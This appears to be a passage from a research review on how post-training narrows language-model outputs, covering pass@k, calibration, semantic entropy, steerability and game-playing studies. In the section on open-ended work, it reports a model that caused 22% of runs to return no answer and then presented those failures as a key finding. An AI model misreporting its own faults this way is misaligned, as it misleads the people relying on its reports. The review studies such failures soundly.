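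The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the set. By the end, problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two sets of harder problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To see what lay behind the average, the team followed 976 problems from outside the training set. The base model had failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. The table shows how many had changed sides by the end of training, and how many correct answers the successful model had given to each:

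| Change after training | Problems | With 2 or more correct answers | With 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved → solved | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Solved → unsolved | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

The tuned model solved some problems that the base model had not, but it failed on four times as many that the base model had solved. The gains are less certain than the losses, since more than half of the newly solved problems rest on one correct answer in 256. If the success rate had not changed, a single success would be equally likely to appear in either model's sample, and five successes would all appear in a given model's sample only about 3% of the time. Three of the gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the losses. More problems had been solvable early in training, 70 of the 265 at epoch 2, so some of the gains apparently did not last.

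The team also varied which problems the model learned from. In each round the model attempted every problem eight times as usual, but the team trained it only on those where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two difficult sets of problems. When the team trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further as the number of successes rose.

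*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that standard RLVR gets no signal from a problem when all eight answers are wrong, because they all score the same. Chen and colleagues gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty so that the model could learn from these failures. The penalty makes the failed attempts less likely and so shifts probability towards answers the model has not yet tried.

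The group with no successes also includes problems the model can sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, although its pass@256 is nearly 100%. All the results also come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single run of each kind of training. Still, the experiment changes only which problems are used for updates, so it is better evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models. It suggests that the fall in pass@256 depends on which problems developers use for training.

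### Whether the loss is inevitable

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that shrinkage and expansion happen at different stages of the same training. At first the model mostly samples methods it already favours, and RLVR reinforces the ones that work, so a better but rare method stays rare. Once a familiar method is close to its maximum probability, its probability can rise only a little more. If the model then happens to try the rare method and gets a higher reward, probability starts to shift toward that method.

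They demonstrate this in a simulation with three actions: a common one with a moderate reward, a rare one with a higher reward, and a common one with no reward. The common rewarded action gains probability at first, then loses it to the rare one. This second stage depends on the rare action having a higher reward. In RLVR, all correct answers get the same reward, so a rare method has this advantage only if it is correct more often than the common one. The model must also keep sampling the rare method, which becomes less likely as entropy falls.

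Evidence from longer training is mixed at best. In both Yue's and Chen's experiments, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. ProRL's developers trained it for an unusually long time to expand its abilities, yet Yang still found a significant crossing. These runs may have ended before a second stage began, but the two-stage account is hard to test if any negative result can be attributed to too little training.

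Yao and colleagues found that GRPO does not always reduce pass@256. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a GRPO-tuned version on five tests. The tuned model equalled the base model on three and beat it on the 2024 AIME, by 73.3% to 66.7%, a difference of two problems. It fell behind only on MMLU-Pro, by 90.6% to 100%. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so someone guessing at random would almost certainly choose the right one within 256 attempts. The base model's perfect score is therefore little evidence of reasoning. The tuned model's lower score does show narrowing, since it never chose the right option on about 9% of the questions.

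Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, takes the opposite view to Yao and proves that under certain conditions every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. In Liu's mathematical model, a language model divides its attempts among a fixed set of strategies that it uses across all problems, and training can only change the proportions. Suppose one strategy solves 70% of problems, another solves the remaining 30%, and the model initially uses each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training moves 99.9% of the attempts to the first strategy, pass@1 rises to 70%, but pass@256 falls to about 77% because the model now rarely tries the only strategy that works on the other 30% of problems.

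The proof holds only if each strategy is the only one, or nearly the only one, that works on some problems. If one strategy does at least as well as the others on every problem, a language model that moves to it loses no ability to solve problems. The mathematical model also excludes new strategies, so it assumes part of its conclusion that RLVR cannot widen the range of problems a language model can solve. It does show how a loss can arise even when training works exactly as intended.

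In practice, training sometimes improves a model with almost no loss in the range of problems it can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) used RLVR to train a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications of what programs should do. The trained model did better than the SFT model it started from at every *k*. With up to 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for the SFT model. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model could not, and failed on only one that the SFT model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* had found very few such gains in its six comparisons. The task may explain the difference, because an SFT model that is still weak at a specialised task has more left to learn than a base model trained on a great deal of mathematics.

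RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy in nearly all of these comparisons, so the losses at large *k* are not a general loss of reasoning. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether much larger models lose as much.

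## Tests of calibration and judgment

A model may solve more problems after tuning but be worse at judging whether its answers are right. Users need to know which answers to trust, and often have only the model's apparent confidence to go on. If a loss of variety makes a model confident whether or not it is right, the narrower output could be a sign of lost judgment even where accuracy has risen.

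Researchers can measure a model's confidence by taking the probability it gives to its answer, asking it to state a percentage, or sampling many answers and checking how often they agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, also include behaviour such as hedging and refusing to answer. They warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated percentages are not, or the reverse.

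### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin, *c*, with the share of answers that are right, *a*:

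$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m-c_m\rvert$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin and *N* is the total. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and an ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Cancio's group used the same measure for injured patients.

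Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A is 99% confident when it is right and 95% confident when it is wrong, while Model B is 99% confident every time:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, with ten bins | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Best corrected confidence | 100% when right, 0% when wrong | 70% every time |
| ECE after correction | 0 | 0 |
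| Brier score after correction | 0 | 0.21 |

The two models have almost the same ECE, but only Model A's confidence can show a user which answers are wrong. Anyone who checks a batch of its answers will find that those marked 95% are always wrong, and can relabel the numbers accordingly. With Model B, the best anyone can do is replace every 99% with 70%, which brings ECE down to zero but doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does distinguish the corrected models.

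Real models fall between these extremes, and a correction worked out on one kind of question may fail on another. But the distinction matters for claims about lost judgment. If tuning raises ECE, the model's confidence may only be on the wrong scale, whereas a drop in AUROC means that signal has lost some information, though another signal may still have it.

### Overconfidence after preference tuning

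OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 drew early attention to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that RLHF can harm calibration even as accuracy improves. They looked for similar figures in the public reports on nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the evidence therefore comes from much smaller open models.

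Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine and science. They then tried two repairs. The first, temperature scaling, sets the temperature to the value that minimises ECE. The second fine-tunes the model on 3,000 questions with their correct letters. The table gives the ECE on 2,000 other questions from the same sources:

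| Model | Accuracy after tuning | ECE after tuning | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 62% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Xiao and colleagues report that pretrained models are typically well calibrated, but that Tulu's calibration error grew during tuning. If all of that error came from overconfidence, Tulu was about 82% confident on average and right 62% of the time.

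Xiao and colleagues trace the overconfidence of preference-tuned models to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, preference tuning tends to make the model favour the popular answer by much more than 70 to 30. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

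Vicuna fits this account poorly. The paper classes it as an RLHF model but describes it as fine-tuned on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT. Overconfidence may therefore not require preference tuning. The sample also makes the problem look more common than it is, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their poor calibration. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they left out, was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

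In the theory of typicality bias, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution just as lowering the temperature would. If that were the only change and the base model had been well calibrated, raising the temperature again would fully correct the overconfidence. Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error in these models, so sharpening probably explains only part of their overconfidence.

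Fine-tuning on correct letters did better because it lowers confidence in wrong answers much more than it raises confidence in right ones. Training strongly corrects a model that is 95% confident in a wrong letter but has little to change when the model is 95% confident in the right one. This should improve discrimination too, but the study measured calibration, accuracy and agreement with human preferences and did not report AUROC.

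Some of fine-tuning's advantage came from training and testing on questions from the same sources. On a separate set of science questions, temperature scaling matched or beat fine-tuning for Tulu and Vicuna, while fine-tuning was clearly better for the other two models. Neither method reduced accuracy, and the fine-tuned models did about as well as before on tests of human preference.

Xiao and colleagues also ask when such a repair is possible. They define a target model as the most accurate model a given architecture could reach with an ECE of zero. A model below that accuracy is "calibratable", meaning it could be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, they say, accuracy and calibration conflict. When they trained Tulu to predict the questions as well as the answers, its accuracy rose to 83%, and its ECE was 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. They place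 the preference-tuned models in the calibratable range and the more heavily trained ones outside it.

The paper concedes that nobody knows where this boundary lies for a real model. ECE alone cannot establish one, because a model can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. For example, a program could keep all of Tulu's answers and report 83% confidence in each, which would give an ECE of zero with no loss of accuracy. A real limit would have to concern confidence that is both calibrated and informative.

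This study did not measure output diversity, but on multiple-choice questions confidence and diversity both come from the probabilities the model gives each answer. A model that gives one letter a probability of 82% will choose that letter in about 82 of 100 samples. Overconfidence in this format means that the samples agree more often than they are right. The narrowing is therefore harmful here, but low diversity is still not a useful warning. As with the hundred eczema diagnoses, agreement alone does not show how often the model is right.

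### Confidence after RLVR

RLVR rewards correct answers and ignores confidence, so it might be expected to damage calibration too. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on five sets of competition problems. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so the results show the effect of further RLVR on a tuned model. The table also includes two methods that reward calibration, RLCR and DCPO:

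| Model | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| After RLVR | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Before RLVR | Stated percentage | 46.4% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| After RLVR | Stated percentage | 57.4% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | Stated percentage | 56.5% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| DCPO | Stated percentage | 60.8% | 0.13 | Not averaged here |

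(Most of these figures are averages of the results on the five sets. The paper's summary gives slightly different values for two of them: 0.248 instead of 0.263 for ECE after RLVR, and 0.796 instead of 0.776 for AUROC before it.)

ECE fell after RLVR, mostly because the model got more questions right. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence nevertheless grew. Their measure of it, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, this measure should never exceed ECE, but it does, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, confidence exceeded accuracy by a wider margin in the typical overconfident answer after training, even though the total error had shrunk.

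The paper's reported confidence figures also do not seem to fit its formula, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. For a 500-token solution with an average probability of 0.98 per token, the product is less than one in 10,000, but the reported average confidence was about 0.88 before training and above 0.98 after it. These figures look like averages per token, which measure how predictable the text is. There is no reason to expect such an average to equal the chance that the answer is right. The rise does show that the model's token choices narrowed during training, but the study did not measure how much complete answers differed.

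AUROC is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the scale. It fell on four of the five mathematics sets, though two of these contain only 30 problems each and the average drop was under 0.03. On three programming tests, where Ma and colleagues repeated the training, AUROC rose every time, with the largest increase, from 0.66 to 0.79, on one version of LiveCodeBench. So in this study, narrower token choices were not consistently associated with worse discrimination.

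In the paper, the RLVR model's plain token probabilities predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.75. The team also trained a separate classifier to predict errors from statistics of the same model's tokens, and it reached an average AUROC of only 0.58. They concluded that RLVR had distorted the model's internal representation, but the higher score from the plain probabilities shows that the classifier had failed to use information that was still available.

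Ma and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons for overconfidence. The first is that maximising accuracy drives a model to give a single correct answer a probability of 1. Their proof shows only that this is one way to get the maximum reward. A model that divides its probability among ten correct answers gets the same reward, as the formula for the optimum of RLVR implied. The second reason is that maximising accuracy conflicts with improving calibration. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so reinforcing them raises average confidence, which is already too high in an overconfident model. This part of the argument holds, but the calculation leaves out that higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. In the experiment this effect was the larger one, since ECE went down.

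### Stated confidence and rewards for it

The evidence on stated percentages is mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research from 2022 and 2023 in which stated percentages were sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. If that holds for a given model, tuning has made its token probabilities less reliable but left it able to report its uncertainty when asked. In Ma's experiment, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities both before and after RLVR, and by the end its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance.

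Rewarding good confidence estimates changed this. RLCR, a 2025 method, adds a Brier score to the ordinary reward. Its average ECE was 0.14, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary RLVR model's stated confidence, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Accuracy was lower on some tests. On the 2024 AIME, it was 33%, compared with 40% for the ordinary model when it also had to state its confidence.

Ma and colleagues designed DCPO to avoid this problem by rewarding the solution and the stated confidence separately. The model first writes its solution, then a marker, then a number for its confidence. The reward for correctness trains only the solution, and the reward for accurate confidence trains only the number. The target for the number combines whether this attempt was right with the share of the eight attempts at the same problem that were right. If five of the eight succeed and the two parts count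 equally, the target is about 81% for a successful attempt and 31% for a failed one.

DCPO kept the accuracy of ordinary RLVR and lowered ECE to 0.13. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.95 on three of the mathematics sets, well above the starting model's figures for either kind of confidence. The model therefore learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than before. Since neither method was designed to make answers more varied, the results suggest that a missing reward explains much of the poor calibration.

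Evaluation can create the same incentive without reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument from Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so developers who select for high scores also select for confident guesses.

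### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Many users cannot see token probabilities or a trustworthy percentage of confidence, but they can ask a question several times. To measure semantic entropy, a program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. Kuhn and colleagues proposed the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector of made-up answers in 2024. If six of ten answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia and four name Sydney, semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, a sign of uncertainty. If all ten name Sydney, it is zero, the same score as if all ten had named Canberra.

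*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested how often this happens, and is the only one of these studies to measure output diversity and error detection together. For 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, ten samples from a tuned model formed a single group. Semantic entropy is always zero on those questions, so its AUROC is 0.5 by definition. Token entropy, which needs only one answer, scored 0.60 on them, a little better than chance.

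To see whether tuning was responsible, Liu compared base models with tuned versions on the first 200 questions:

| Model | Training | Questions with a single group of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruction-tuned | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B line | Base → SFT → DPO | 0% → 1.5% → 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B line | Base → SFT → DPO and RLVR | 0% → 0% → 0.5% |

The change is always in the same direction, but its size varies greatly between recipes. In the Mistral line, DPO left token entropy at 66% of the base level (0.78 nats compared with 1.18). Liu concludes that DPO causes most of the loss. For the Mistral line, this conclusion rests on a difference between three questions and eight.

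Liu's method of grouping answers is a bigger problem. The main figures count two answers as the same if they share at least 40% of all the pairs of neighbouring letters that occur in either. "The capital is Sydney" and "The capital is Canberra" share 54%, so they would form one group even though they name different capitals. Liu considers the method conservative because grouping by embeddings gives an even higher share, 79%. But embeddings can also miss a single decisive word, as they probably did with Olmo 3's answers on CRUXEval. Base models tend to go off topic, which would make their answers look different under either method. Part of the gap between base and tuned models may therefore come from off-topic text rather than real disagreement about the answer.

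The share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, it fell from 32% when answers stopped at 40 tokens to 8% at 200 tokens. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.5% for 200-token answers to 200 questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 8%.

A stricter version of semantic entropy, which uses a separate model to judge whether answers imply one another, scored only 0.51 over all 200 questions, presumably including many on which the samples disagreed. The detector can miss a mistake that the samples repeat, but disagreement among samples also seems to have been a poor guide to mistakes on TruthfulQA. Its questions are unusually hard for any such method, because a model that has learned a misconception may assign it high probability, with or without tuning.

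The result was different in mathematics. On 500 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B's token entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.72. If the model answered only the half of the problems on which its entropy was lowest, its accuracy would rise from 84% to 93%. Longer solutions were more often wrong, and length alone was a better signal than entropy, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 96% if the model answered only the half with the shortest solutions. Liu acknowledges that entropy added nothing to length as a signal.

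Liu also cites detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. HALT reached an AUROC of 0.88 on a tuned Qwen model, and HalluShift reached 0.90 on TruthfulQA. Such detectors may partly learn which kinds of question a model gets wrong. Even so, they suggest that when a model repeats one mistake in every sample, its internal activity can still contain some sign of unreliability that repeated sampling no longer reveals to the user.

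### Variability as error

Researchers who study human judgment start from the opposite concern, that judgments vary too much. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, treats unwanted variability as a fault. If two judges would give the same offender very different sentences, at least one of the sentences is wrong. By that standard, a model that gives a different diagnosis each time for the same case is unreliable, and tuning that makes its answers consistent improves it.

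The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that a model estimates a number many times. Its bias is how far its average estimate is from the truth, and its noise is the standard deviation of its estimates around that average. Each error is the bias plus a random deviation, and the deviations average out to zero, so

$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{noise}^2$$

If a model's answers have a bias of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing all the noise lowers the error to 9. But if tuning removes the noise and also doubles the bias to 6, the error rises to 36, and the consistent model is worse than the erratic one. Removing all the noise lowers the error only if the resulting bias is below 5.

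How much anyone gains from consistency depends on how they use the model, because averaging several independent estimates also removes noise:

| | Bias | Noise | Error of one estimate | Error of the average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3 | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Noise removed | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Noise removed, bias doubled | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A person who asks once gains a great deal from the consistent model with a bias of 3. A person who already averages 16 estimates gains almost nothing, and would lose if the bias rose to just 4, which would make the error 16. Averaging can't reduce bias, because the bias is the same in every estimate.

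Users can detect noise, unlike bias, without knowing the true value. If sixteen estimates differ widely, a user can see that any one of them may be far off, but sixteen identical estimates look equally reassuring whether the bias is 0 or 6. Removing noise can therefore make a model more accurate and its remaining mistakes harder to notice.

The equation applies only to questions with a right answer. Differences between 16 stories are not noise, because nobody wanted the stories to be the same. When a question has a right answer, anyone who calls a fall in variety a loss of judgment has to show that bias rose or that confidence stopped tracking accuracy. In Ma's mathematics tests, accuracy rose by 11 points and expected calibration error fell as the model's token choices narrowed, so for most problems the narrowing accompanied better answers.

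### Judgment in open-ended work

Questions with answer keys test only part of what people mean by judgment. Judgment also includes noticing that a plan is failing, telling an important result from an accident, and recognising when someone else's work is better. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested this by giving models tasks from its staff's work and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees.

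Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

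The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

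In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two research agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They responded to problems raised in reviews by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

These evaluations do not establish a link between sticking with a first attempt and diversity collapse. They scored finished models on single pieces of work and did not compare them with their base models or relate the scores to how varied their outputs were. Sticking with a first attempt also differs from producing the same attempt every time. An agent could choose a new plan in each of 16 runs and never revise any of them, or start every run with the same plan and abandon it as soon as it failed.

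Models' preference for their own work may have another source. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 experiment in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user supplied it. The wording was identical, so the difference came from the format of the conversation.

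## Tests of adaptation to new information and new domains

Sampling the same prompt many times shows a model's default answers, but not how those answers change when the prompt contains new information. Users often supply such information as examples. A user might list ten film reviews labelled positive or negative, then an eleventh with no label. The model can already judge a review, and the examples only show what the user wants. Or a user might list one person's answers to ten survey questions, then ask how that person would answer an eleventh. To do this well, the model has to adjust its prediction from what most people would say towards what the earlier answers suggest.

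*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability elicitation from in-context steerability, a model's ability to shift its output distribution to fit new information in the prompt.

### Predicting one person's answers

The team assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many, a model has to predict an individual's survey answers, ratings or votes, and in others it has to estimate an unknown distribution from a few random draws. The team compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and kept the best result, so an awkward format is unlikely to explain a tuned model's poor score.

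They first measured accuracy, or how often a model's most likely answer was the right one, and ran the same test on eight ordinary benchmarks:

| Tasks | Comparisons | Lower after tuning | No significant difference | Higher after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The paper's counts leave out one comparison in each row. If tuning made no difference, only about two of the 76 comparisons would show a significant fall by chance. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference tuning teaches.

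Tuned models look far worse when measured by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, loss rose after tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11, fell in 3 and did not change significantly in 11. On tasks with free-text answers, it rose in 117 of 144 comparisons and fell in 2.

But log-loss penalises narrowness directly. Suppose two models pick the same answers to four-option questions and are right 40% of the time. A model that gives its chosen answer a probability of 40% and the others 20% each has an average loss of 1.33. One that gives its chosen answer 97% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 2.78. Accuracy is more independent evidence, because sharpening a distribution does not change which answer is most likely. The 35 falls in accuracy therefore mean that tuning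 changed how the models ranked the answers, as well as their confidence.

Those counts do not show how large the falls were. Sorensen and colleagues give detailed figures for five multiple-choice tasks, one of which uses up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey to predict the next. The table averages the five, and adds the share of valid answers that were distinct when the tuned models answered other open-ended prompts:

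| Model | Distinct answers after tuning | Loss, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned | Accuracy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | About 5% | 1.53 → 5.08 | 0.04 → 0.22 | 42.0% → 42.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | About 5% | 1.56 → 4.41 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 45.4% → 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 30% | 1.64 → 1.69 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 40.5% → 41.1% |

Tuned Llama gave the most varied answers, and its loss and calibration hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues also found it reasonably well calibrated. This may not mean that narrower models adapt worse, because overconfidence raises both loss and calibration error, however well a model uses the examples. Accuracy does not follow the same order. Gemma was as narrow as Qwen, yet its average accuracy rose slightly. On the survey task, accuracy fell in all three models, but by no more than 2.2 points.

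### Strong priors or too many single-answer tasks

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong priors, meaning expectations that a few examples cannot easily override. Suppose survey respondents are either religious or secular, and a secular person is twice as likely as a religious one to give each answer in the prompt. A model that starts from even odds will put the probability that the person is secular at 97% after five answers. A model that starts with a 99% probability that the person is religious will put the probability of a secular person at only 24% after five answers, but at 91% after ten. If strong priors are the cause, the gap between base and tuned models should eventually close as examples accumulate. The main results average over different numbers of examples, so they cannot show whether the gap closes.

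They also suggest that developers train too much on tasks with a single right answer. In one experiment, they trained base models on about 3,900 sequences from ordinary benchmarks and counted the distinct valid answers in 100 samples when the prompt gave three examples. The count fell from 37 to 21, but average accuracy on the steerability tasks stayed the same. A small amount of single-answer training can therefore narrow a model's outputs without making it worse at using examples. Developers' own tuning is far more extensive, so this explanation remains possible. It is also compatible with the explanation based on strong priors, because training on single answers could be what creates them.

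The team's remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on the kind of task the tests require. Each training sequence contains a task description and a series of examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. The standard version starts from the base model, so it avoids the damage rather than repairing it. On tasks from sources outside the training set, its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and was lower in 2. Its loss was lower than the base model's in 14 of the 15, as one might expect from a method that trains on loss, and its calibration was the best of the three versions of the model in 9.

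One variant tested whether Spectrum Tuning could repair instruction-tuned models. Before retraining, their average loss was 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards, their loss was 8% higher than the standard models' and their accuracy was slightly better. Either the ability had survived instruction tuning or the models relearned it from about 39,000 sequences. But Spectrum Tuning does not produce a good chatbot. The standard Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow format rules, compared with 81% for the ordinary tuned model.

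### Using the history of a game

A game played over several rounds also requires a model to learn from what has happened so far. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions by people in such games. In one, a seller who knows whether a product is good tells a buyer about it, and the buyer decides whether to trust the seller. The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to each possible decision with what people did. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22, after the researchers excluded pairs in which either model failed to answer in the required form or neither predicted well.

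The tuned models did better, however, when there was no history to use:

| Decision | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
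| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models how people ought to behave. That helps with simple, isolated decisions but not when players start to bluff, retaliate or lose trust in each other. This pattern counts against a general loss of ability, which would have made the tuned models worse everywhere.

It also casts some doubt on the idea that enough evidence overrides strong priors, since the tuned models fell behind as evidence accumulated. But the comparison is confounded, because people's behaviour also becomes harder to predict from general norms as a game goes on. Base models may also benefit from a transcript simply because it shows them what kind of text they are continuing.

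Base models still won by about five to one when both models received the same prompt format, so format does not explain the result. The effect also seems to hold in larger models. In bargaining, the base models' typical lead in correlation was 0.22 below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 at 14 billion or more. The 120 pairs come from only 23 model families, so they are not independent tests. Shapira and colleagues attribute the result to the narrowing of outputs, but they rely on earlier research for evidence of that narrowing and do not compare how much outputs narrowed in each pair.

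### Games that punish predictability

In some games, narrowing is itself the failure. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the likeliest move. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters:

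| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu 3, final version | −34 | −34 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50 | −38 |

The tuned models' next move was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models' predictability changed little or in no consistent direction. The tuned models' behaviour therefore depended more on the last result, but they lost more often because the best strategy was to be unpredictable after every result.

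A similar pattern appeared when West and Potts asked for ten random integers from 0 to 10. Truly random lists and the base model's lists most often contained three repeats, while the tuned models' lists most often contained none. The tuned models were using their earlier answers to avoid repeats, in line with the common human misconception that random lists rarely contain them.

For single random integers, the researchers also raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until their token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less even than the base model's, because much of the added probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

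The results for poetry were more mixed. In all four contests, human judges rated a poem by the 70-billion-parameter base model the most original. They never rated one of its poems the most pleasant, and they preferred one overall in a single contest. This is weak evidence about creativity in general, because each contest included only five poems per model, but it fits the theory that raters reward familiar text.

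### Exploring unfamiliar options

Sometimes a model can get new information only by trying something. Researchers test how models handle this with bandit problems, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the chosen one. A player who settles on one option too early may never discover the best one.

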